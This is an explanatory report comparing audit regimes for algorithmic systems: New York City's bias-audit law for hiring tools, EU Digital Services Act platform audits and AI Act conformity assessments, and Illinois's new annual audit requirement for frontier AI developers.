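Employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion in the city must have an independent auditor examine it every year. A retail chain that uses a vendor's CV-screening tool, for example, would have to commission the audit, and the vendor would have no duty. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) attributes this mainly to the city's limited jurisdiction, since the companies that build such tools are unlikely to be based in New York.

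The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department's rules limit this phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgement or other factors. An employer that interviews applicants strictly in order of the tool's score therefore needs an audit, but one that gives the score the same weight as a recruiter's reading of the CV does not.

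The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website, with results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It must also tell candidates that it will use the tool, what the tool assesses, and how to request an alternative process or an accommodation. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 a day, so a year without an audit could cost up to about $550,000. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the fine might apply to each candidate separately, which would make the total far higher.

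The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. Other laws still forbid discrimination, but *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that a different body, the city's Commission on Human Rights, enforces the local anti-discrimination law.

### Why few employers published an audit

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers for the documents the law requires. It found audit reports from 18 employers and candidate notices from 13. Gerchick and colleagues count 13 unique audit reports in that study, possibly because some employers had posted the same report.

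An employer that has posted no audit might not use such a tool, might use one but have decided that its recruiters don't rely on it enough for the law to apply, or might be breaking the law. An outsider can't tell which without knowing how much weight the recruiters give the tool's score, and usually only the employer knows that. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the absence of an audit is not evidence of a violation. Jacob Metcalf, who co-wrote the study, said the law gives employers "almost unlimited discretion" over whether it applies to them, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024).

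Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although an industry report says more than 98% of them use software to track applicants. This gap suggests that some companies are breaking the law, but it can't show how many. Such software often scores or ranks people, but not always, and some of these companies may do little hiring in New York.

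An early version of the rules would have covered most automated hiring tools. Groves and colleagues attribute the narrower final version to industry lobbying. They read the 46 comments that the department received in its last consultation, in January 2023. The commenters included 13 civil society organisations (including some of the study's authors), seven developers of hiring systems and six employment law firms. Labour unions were poorly represented, although the law was meant to protect people looking for work.

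Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers stopped using the tools altogether, even without enforcement. These employers also have no audit to post. Whether applicants benefited depends on what replaced the software, since the fake-CV experiments found plenty of discrimination by human recruiters.

The employers' discretion probably also makes the published results look better than those of the average tool. An employer that privately measures an impact ratio of 0.6 can decide that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and publish nothing. Correcting this would require a legal definition that an outsider can check, such as whether the software scores or ranks applicants, rather than better auditors.

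### The impact ratio and the applicants it leaves out

For a tool that selects applicants, the law defines a group's impact ratio as its selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". An employer with a lower ratio has to justify it, but a higher ratio does not protect an employer if another part of its selection process is unlawful.

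Many applicants do not state their sex or race. Auditors under Local Law 144 leave these people out of the calculation and report how many there were. If 20 more people had applied without stating their sex, and the tool had rejected them all, the calculated results for men and women would be the same.

| Who the 20 were | Women's selection rate | Men's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
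| Unknown, so left out | 40/100 | 50/100 | 0.80 |
| All women | 40/120 | 50/100 | 0.67 |
| All men | 40/100 | 50/120 | 0.96 |
| Ten women and ten men | 40/110 | 50/110 | 0.80 |

The published figure would be 0.80 in every case. If most of the 20 were women, the true ratio would be below the four-fifths threshold, but readers could not tell this from the audit.

The law does not require auditors to report how many of these applicants the tool selected, so Gerchick and colleagues allowed for all the possibilities. Suppose that a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* advance, and that *x* applicants are of unknown group. The group's selection rate then lies within these bounds:

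*s*/(*a* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*)

The lower bound is the group's selection rate if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them. The upper bound is the rate if the tool selected them all instead. In the example, the women's rate is between 40/120 and 60/120. Gerchick and colleagues hold the comparison group's rate fixed. Doing the same with the men's rate of 0.5 gives an impact ratio between 0.67 and 1.

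When they applied this method to the published audits, the lower bound fell below 0.8 for 70% of the impact ratios. They concede that the applicants whose sex or race is unknown probably do not all belong to one group. If these applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the known ones, the share would fall to 28%. The audits do not contain the information needed to choose between the two assumptions. In 83% of audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest.

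An auditor could publish such bounds without any change in the law. Reporting the selection rate of applicants who did not state their sex or race would narrow the bounds further.

### What the published audits measured

The six researchers on Gerchick's team spent hundreds of hours over 18 months looking for audits. The department kept no public register, employers put the reports in different parts of their websites, and some overwrote one year's audit with the next. By early November 2024 the team had found 44 reports from 31 organisations. These contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of position. Three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, had produced more than half of the reports.

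At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, while 96% of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8. Both findings can be true because one audit can report many ratios. A full table has two ratios for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for their combinations, or 23 in all. If each ratio independently had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of full tables would include at least one below that level.

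Some of these low ratios could therefore be chance results in small groups. None came from a comparison by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool selected a group of non-White applicants at less than four fifths of the rate for a group of White applicants. The other 59% showed no clear trend.

Several weaknesses come from the rules, so even a careful auditor would reproduce them. For tools that give scores, the auditor must count how many people in each group score above the sample's median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

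The rules also let an auditor pool the records of several employers that use the same tool. For example, a large chain might advance 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women, while a small one advances 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The small chain's own ratio would be 0.4, but both chains could post the pooled ratio of 520/550, or about 0.95. An auditor may also omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

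Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from HireVue, the vendor whose earlier audit Brookings criticised, seemed to contain results from the same underlying analyses, with no statement that they did. Gerchick and colleagues call these "silent duplicates" and found them only in audits by DCI Consulting Group. Pooling data across employers, which is lawful, may explain the duplicates, but the researchers could not establish the cause in every case. An applicant to JetBlue could not tell from its report how many of the people in the figures had applied to JetBlue.

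Auditors were responsible for other faults. The law allows "test data" when too little real data exists, and 16% of the reports used it. One auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores give every group about the same result whatever the tool does, so such an audit cannot measure the tool's bias. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which cannot happen if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, as the law prescribes. Some reports gave selection rates that did not match the numbers of applicants in the same table.

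A few auditing firms drew conclusions that their data could not support. One said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. Companies can easily use such verdicts for audit washing. The law does not require auditors to pass or fail a tool, and it provides no rule for deciding which verdict to give.

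### Publicity instead of a pass mark

The law's designers relied on publicity to improve the tools. They expected applicants to see the audit figures, employers and vendors to want to protect their reputations, and competition between auditors to spread good practice. *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a comment on the draft rules by the research non-profit Data & Society, describes the law as requiring employers to account openly for how their systems treat real job seekers.

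Leaving out a threshold can reasonably be defended. Gerchick and colleagues mention the risk of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor selects the data or the model that produces the best figures, and a legal minimum of 0.8 would give every employer a reason to want this. The law also brought results into the open. HireVue put its voluntary audit behind a non-disclosure agreement, but the law required its customers to post results on their own websites, which is how researchers noticed the duplicates.

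Publishing audit results works only if people can find the figures, understand them and act on them. Few applicants can afford to turn down a job because of a table of impact ratios, and the table may describe another employer's applicants. Employers also have little incentive to publish. Posting a ratio of 0.6 gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim, and an employer that posts nothing risks a fine only if the department notices.

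Groves and colleagues studied how the law worked for auditors. They sent 42 invitations and interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023, so their findings describe the law's first six months. Not every firm with a published audit agreed to take part, and the big consultancies that audit platforms under European law were not yet working in New York.

The interviewees said that practical and cultural obstacles made it very hard to get data from employers and vendors. The law makes this worse by placing the duty on the employer, when the vendor may hold the records and has no obligation to the auditor. It also sets no minimum level of access. An auditor who cannot get an employer's own logs may have to choose between using pooled data, using test data and losing the client, so limited access may explain some of the weak methods in the published audits.

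The interviewees also disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Groves and colleagues distinguish four auditor roles, with different functions and services. The law requires an auditor only to produce a report. Auditors who wanted to make hiring fairer had to do so in other ways, such as advising clients on model design, governance or the law. That recreates the conflict of interest that arises when advisers later audit the results of their own advice. The law bars auditors with a financial stake in the tool or the employer, but Groves and colleagues found its definition of independence unclear.

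### The Comptroller's audit of the department

In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, defended its record before the City Council (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the previous administration had given it no new resources for the law. She also said that it had held roundtables with auditors, businesses and civil rights groups, preferred to educate employers first, and had not received a significant number of complaints.

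The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, then examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The report, published in December 2025, called the enforcement system "ineffective". Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports two complaints in those two years. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline posing as people with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. Both writers work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.

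Misrouted calls can explain only part of why there were so few complaints. If real callers got through no more often than the test callers, two complaints would imply about eight attempts, which is still very few in a city of more than eight million people. A more likely reason is that applicants can't see violations. Someone who receives no notice cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or had no tool. A department that waits for complaints will therefore learn little about the employers that disclose the least.

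The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and where the results appeared. No court or agency had confirmed any of them, but the gap is too wide to be explained by differences of judgement alone. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and an arrangement for technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but used neither.

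The sample was also limited to companies with published audits, because its 32 names came from lists of such companies that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The review could therefore test the quality of published audits, but could not identify employers that should have published one and had not.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to train staff, track complaints, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations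 the Comptroller had identified. The accepted changes should improve how it deals with employers that publish audits, but it refused the changes most likely to reach employers that don't publish them.

### Enforcement in 2026

The department's leadership changed within weeks, when Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 and appointed Samuel Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to lead it. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes lawsuits and settlements from the first months over delivery workers' pay and employment agencies' illegal fees.

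In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), given in May, Levine also reported a budget of about $78.5 million for the coming year and permission to employ 561 people, the most in the department's history, though it had only 409 staff at the time. His long list of the year's cases included none about a bias audit. In a speech around the start of October, he emphasised enforcing existing laws against technology companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert to the law firm's clients, includes algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. It also reports a new Research and Analytics Division for complex investigations that rely on data, which could help with Mayuga's complaint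 about expertise.

The City Council has taken smaller steps. A bill introduced in May would create an office of AI oversight inside the department, with an online portal for complaints and the power to recommend enforcement. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026) lists it as in committee. A portal would stop complaints from being lost to misrouted calls, but applicants would still have to know that a tool had assessed them. The Council has also ordered a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees, in *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026).

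Other lawmakers have adopted parts of the New York model without the audit. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes a Connecticut law, effective from October 2027, that borrows from Local Law 144 but requires only notices to applicants and employees. Courts there may consider an employer's tests for bias when judging a discrimination claim, which gives employers some reason to test voluntarily. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even unintentionally. It does not require them to test for such effects, as New York does, but New York allows employers to keep using a tool whatever its audit shows.

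## Audits under the European Union's platform and AI laws

Auditors of the largest online platforms in the European Union have to decide whether the company obeyed the law, whereas New York's law requires auditors to calculate figures without judging them. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a yearly audit of each designated platform or search engine that reaches at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates and supervises these services. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit in August 2026 and classed ChatGPT as a search engine.

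The EU's AI Act, which covers hiring software, credit scoring and much else, relies far less on outside auditors than the EU's platform law does. Most companies that sell high-risk AI systems will assess those systems themselves.

### What auditors and platforms must do

Under Article 37 of the DSA, the platform chooses its auditor and pays for the audit. The auditor may not sell the platform other services connected with the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. Its fee may not depend on the result, and it may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the detailed rules, requires the platform to check that the auditor is independent and competent before hiring it. The firm that audits the platform's accounts can also do this audit.

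The platform has to give the auditor all the necessary data and access to staff, premises and algorithms, and may not influence the auditor's methods. The auditor's conclusion on compliance with each obligation is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and is given with reasonable assurance. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion has to explain why.

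Several duties concern recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products each person sees. A platform must explain the main factors behind its recommendations and offer a version that does not rely on profiling the user. It must also consider these systems when it assesses (Article 34) and reduces (Article 35) "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. Auditors must analyse evidence about the algorithms, such as logs and technical documents, but they need to test the algorithms only if they have reasonable doubts about compliance or judge that tests are necessary. The preamble suggests adversarial testing and experiments in simulated environments.

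If the auditor's opinion is anything other than "positive", the platform has one month to adopt an audit implementation report. In that report, the platform must either explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or justify not following them and describe any alternative measures. The platform must publish the audit within three months, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The Commission can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but it must first establish a breach itself and cannot rely on a negative opinion alone.

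A service's first audited period starts four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the auditor has a year from then to finish. ChatGPT's first audit is therefore due around the end of 2027, and the public may not see it until early 2028.

### The published audits

Platforms published the first round of audits, covering 19 services, in late 2024. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of them, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025).

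| Auditor | Some of the services it audited |
|---|---|
| EY | Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Google Search, Pinterest, Snapchat |
| KPMG | TikTok, AliExpress (first round) |
| Deloitte | LinkedIn, Booking.com |
| FTI Consulting | X (first round), Pornhub |
| BDO | X (second round) |

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits, though KPMG has an interest in presenting the system favourably. The share of obligations with a positive conclusion rose from 72% to 79%, and the share with a negative one fell from 11% to 6%. The share of services with a negative overall opinion hardly changed, at 16 of 19 in the first round and 19 of 23 in the second.

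The rule that one failure makes the whole opinion negative explains most of this difference. If a platform had 75 obligations and a 6% chance of failing each one independently, it would have about a 1% chance of avoiding a negative overall opinion. The overall opinion is therefore a poor measure of how serious a platform's failures were. The most common failure in the second round, which auditors found in 43% of audits, was that the platform did not properly tell people who reported illegal content what it had decided or how to challenge the decision.

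Auditors also used the three labels differently. In 2025, BDO reached no negative conclusion on any of X's obligations but still gave it a negative overall opinion, because it could not judge ten provisions that the Commission was investigating. EY faced the same difficulty with Facebook and Instagram and issued no overall opinion. An audit of the Google Play app store, published by Google (2025), splits "negative" into partial compliance, partial compliance that the company has since remedied, and non-compliance.

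The auditors also followed different standards. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) followed the accountants' standard, ISAE 3000. FTI had followed ISACA's guidelines for information-systems auditors and defined reasonable assurance as a level of comfort "considered adequate given the likely benefits achieved". That is looser than the Commission's definition, which requires a high level of confidence.

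There are reasons to be cautious about ranking platforms by their audit results. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in the first round, but it had the highest share of them in the second, with the same auditor. The share may be high partly because the auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law, and KPMG's count applied it to every obligation in that article. Stripchat, a pornography site, was the only service with a fully positive opinion in the second round, although the Commission had been investigating its protection of minors since May 2025.

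### Whose definition of compliance

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) examines most of the first-round reports and finds that auditors avoided interpreting the law. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content but does not define how often that is. EY's contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, excluded opinions on legal interpretation, so EY used the law's wording as its audit criteria and added Meta's own definitions where these existed. Facebook's threshold was seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block.

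An audit on this basis checks whether a company follows its own reading of the law. Holznagel argues that the DSA requires auditors to assess compliance with the law itself, and that they should form their own view even if they then disagree with each other. The problem stems partly from the Commission's regulation, which requires auditors to base their criteria on information from the platform, including its benchmarks. If the platform meets a benchmark that the auditor thinks could be better, the preamble prescribes an opinion of "positive with comments".

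Holznagel also found little testing of the platforms as users experience them. EY inspected YouTube's recommender code and documentation to confirm that the main factors matched those on YouTube's website. But it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms, saying that algorithms may not always work as intended. This is a weak excuse, since that possibility is a good reason to test them. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements. According to KPMG, auditors in the second round reached no negative conclusions on recommender transparency, but platforms still explained too little about how much weight each factor carries.

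The most serious gap was that auditors declined to judge obligations that the Commission was already investigating. EY skipped 14 provisions for Facebook and KPMG skipped six for TikTok. They were following guidance from the European Contact Group, an association of large audit firms. The group argues that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor has not seen and that this evidence could change the conclusion. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

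Holznagel finds no basis in Article 37 for these omissions. EY stated that Facebook had cooperated fully, so lack of access does not explain them. Auditors always face the risk that someone else has better evidence, and they usually respond by gathering enough to support a conclusion and stating its limits. The omissions also leave regulators and the public with no independent view of compliance with the obligations that give most reason for concern.

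### Two audits of X and the Commission's decision

FTI did not follow the industry's guidance. In X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), FTI concluded that X had not assessed systemic risks rigorously enough and that its measures to reduce them were ineffective, even though the Commission was investigating both matters. For instance, X had a policy of leaving borderline posts online but showing them to fewer people. X had treated this policy only as a safeguard, and FTI wanted it to examine whether the policy also created risks.

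X refused to implement these recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. It then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO declined to judge the provisions under investigation. Of the 19 services in the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, in its first non-compliance decision under the DSA. The breaches concerned X's paid blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*), and researchers' access to data (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). Both audits had covered all three subjects.

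| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 | Commission, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to deceive users through design | Negative | No conclusion | Breach: the checkmark misleads users |
| To keep a searchable archive of advertisements | Positive with comments | No conclusion | Breach: the archive is opaque and unreliable |
| To give researchers access to public data | Positive | No conclusion | Breach: X put obstacles in their way |

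FTI agreed with the Commission on only one of the three duties, and apparently for a different reason. In the summary of its findings, FTI criticises X for having no established process to detect deceptive design but does not mention the checkmarks. On advertisements, FTI noticed that the archive was impractical to search but still judged that X complied. The Commission had published its preliminary view on all three points in July 2024, six weeks before FTI finished, so FTI had a clear reason to test them closely. FTI was the most critical auditor of the first round, yet it missed much of what the regulator found. BDO did not contradict the Commission because it gave readers no conclusion.

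Conclusions also changed with the auditor on obligations that the Commission was not investigating. FTI had reached negative conclusions on at least four of these, including the protection of minors, where it criticised X's weak age checks. BDO's conclusions on the same four were positive or positive with comments. The labels alone don't show whether X had improved or BDO was more lenient. Follow-up could also be limited. On the duty to tell users about independent bodies that settle disputes, X (2025) recorded in its implementation report that the conclusion was "positive with comments" but came with no recommendation to implement.

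In the first round of audits, KPMG gave no opinion on how the marketplace AliExpress assessed and reduced systemic risks. In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failing in those duties (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). The case concerned unsafe toys, dangerous cosmetics and counterfeit clothing. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate. Its rival Temu had not published an audit by December 2025 and was fined €200 million for similar breaches earlier in 2026.

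### Who checks high-risk AI systems

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, works more like product safety law. Before selling an AI system, the company that developed it (the "provider") must show that the system meets the legal requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment.

Under the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product that already needs outside approval under certain EU laws, as many medical devices do, or if it helps keep such a product safe. A system is also high-risk if its use falls within one of eight areas listed in Annex III, which include biometrics, education, employment, credit, policing and migration. A provider can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, unless the system profiles people.

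| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| CV screening, credit scoring, exam marking and most other Annex III uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition in public places | The provider if it fully applies harmonised standards, otherwise a notified body |
| Biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities | As above, but a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body |
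| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the existing product law requires, often a notified body |

The vendor of the CV-screening tool would therefore not need an outside auditor. It would check its own quality management system, compare its technical documents with the act's requirements, and confirm that its design process and plan for monitoring the tool match those documents. The requirements cover risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. The vendor would then sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark and register the tool in an EU database. A substantial change to the tool requires a new assessment. For a system that keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial.

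A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out conformity assessments. For a biometric system, it examines the provider's quality management system and technical documents. It can see the training data, request further tests or run its own. It can examine the trained model only if other ways of checking compliance have proved insufficient. As with a DSA audit, the provider chooses and pays the notified body, but the body must not advise the provider or have helped design the system.

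Each member state names a notifying authority, which assesses, approves and monitors these bodies. It may leave much of this work to the national accreditation body. The Commission and other member states can object to a new body before it starts work. If the Commission finds that a body no longer meets the requirements, it can ask the member state to suspend or withdraw the approval. National market surveillance authorities supervise the AI systems once they are on sale. DSA auditors have no equivalent approval. The platform judges whether its auditor is qualified, and the public learns which auditor it chose when the audit report is published.

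### Harmonised standards and the delayed dates

The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and measures against bias in the training data, but gives no figures for either. Harmonised standards are meant to make such requirements precise enough to check. The Commission asks European standards organisations to write them and publishes references to the finished standards in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows a referenced standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Companies may choose not to follow the standards, but must then demonstrate compliance in another way.

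The presumption gives whoever writes the standards considerable influence over what the law means in practice. A standard on bias that required the CV vendor to measure impact ratios but set no minimum would leave the same gap as New York's law, and authorities would still have to presume that the tool met the requirement.

The standards also determine whether biometric systems need an outside assessment. Providers must use a notified body until suitable standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, exist. After that, a provider that applies them in full may assess itself, so finishing the standards will reduce outside scrutiny of some of the most sensitive systems.

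The two main standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, gave the work to a joint committee, which missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025. The committee's first draft to reach public consultation did so in October 2025 and covered quality management systems. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because it addresses an organisation's own goals, while the Act protects people's health, safety and rights.

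The act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the standards were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The conformity assessment of hiring software therefore has no track record to compare with that of New York's audits or the DSA's.

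### Outside evaluators of general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, fall under separate rules that have applied since August 2025. Providers of the most capable ones must evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks, but the act does not require them to hire an independent auditor. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused.

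Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A company may skip outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. It may also proceed without evaluators if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days, finds none who are qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

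Signatories also agree to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model after its release, including a version with few safety restrictions, so that the evaluators can look for risks that earlier tests missed. The company selects the evaluators and decides what access is adequate. The second exception, for companies that cannot find qualified evaluators, could become important because few people do this work full-time and a company could set qualifications so demanding that nobody meets them.

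The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. These experts do not depend on the company for the work, unlike DSA auditors or evaluators under the code.

### Process and harm

Critics often say that European audits check procedures when they should look for harm. For example, a video platform might notice that its feed shows self-harm videos to 14-year-olds and introduce a filter. An auditor can confirm that the platform scored the risk, approved the filter and kept the minutes, without learning whether children see fewer of these videos. Albert found that first-round auditors mostly limited themselves to such checks. Scott and Jahangir (2026) observe in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026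 Risk Reports* that the reports do not address whether companies keep users safe.

In the auditors' defence, the DSA imposes duties of process, such as requiring platforms to assess risks diligently. An auditor can verify this with high confidence, but nobody can be as confident about how much a recommender system affected an election. The Commission regards audits as only one source of information, alongside its own investigations and researchers' work. Its case against AliExpress shows that it can pursue actual harm when the audit contains nothing useful.

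This defence works for harms that are hard to measure, but auditors also neglected effects they could have checked easily. Campaigners complained that Facebook's feed without profiling was "non-sticky", meaning that a user's choice of it did not last. An auditor with a phone could have checked this in minutes, but EY did not mention it. The Commission's regulation also requires auditors to check more than procedures. They must assess whether a platform's measures are effective, and compare how it dealt with each risk before and after introducing them.

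For the video platform, an auditor could compare logs from before and after the filter was introduced. If the share of teenage accounts that received a self-harm video fell from 6% to 4%, the filter helped. The auditor would still need a criterion for deciding whether 4% was acceptable, and a better audit method would not provide one. Dahlgren and Wagner (2025) discuss the strengths and weaknesses of quantitative and qualitative methods for such audits.

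The same criticism applies to the AI Act, because its conformity assessments concentrate on documents and management. Checks on data, design and test results are a reasonable start, since there are no rejected applicants to study before a hiring tool is on sale. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale, but they collect that evidence themselves, and an outsider may see it only if an authority asks for it.

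The third round of DSA audits, which platforms began publishing in late 2026, suggests that auditors can judge substance when a regulator has said what it expects. The Commission issued guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and most companies now measure themselves against those guidelines. Pornhub refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that doing so would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant for the second year running. FTI cannot force Pornhub to change its policy, so any further step is up to the Commission.

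## American audit rules for frontier AI developers

As of December 2026, no American law in force requires a frontier developer to undergo an outside audit. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" setting out how they manage catastrophic risks. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Under both laws, outsiders mostly have to rely on a developer's own assurance that it follows its framework.

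Illinois will require annual audits starting in 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. California has passed two laws about auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. The federal government has a voluntary agreement with six companies.

### The compulsory audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, in early July 2026. DLA Piper (2026) finds it very similar to the California and New York laws, apart from its audit provision.

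The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company that only rents such a model, like the CV vendor in earlier examples, is exempt. The act concerns catastrophic risk, so it does not cover biased hiring decisions. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack unsupervised, or evading control.

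From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, each developer must hire an independent third party every year to conduct an audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as covering the act's obligations in general, but the act's text refers only to "this Section", which contains the duties on frameworks and public reports. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor would examine them mainly where the framework mentions them.

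The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for model weights, and risks from the developer's internal use of its models. The act does not set the thresholds. It requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so they write most of the criteria for their audits.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to finish testing each model for help with biological weapons before releasing it. The auditor can compare the date of each of the year's releases with the date of the test report. If one test finished two days after the release, that is a deviation, and the auditor must judge whether it was material. If the developer had promised such tests only "where appropriate", the auditor might have nothing to report. A developer can also remove a promise from its framework before breaking it. It needs no approval to do so, but must publish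 the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The act does not expressly ban the auditor from selling the developer advice, and it sets no cooling-off period for former employees and no limit on how many years an auditor may serve. However, the audit report must disclose conflicts of interest.

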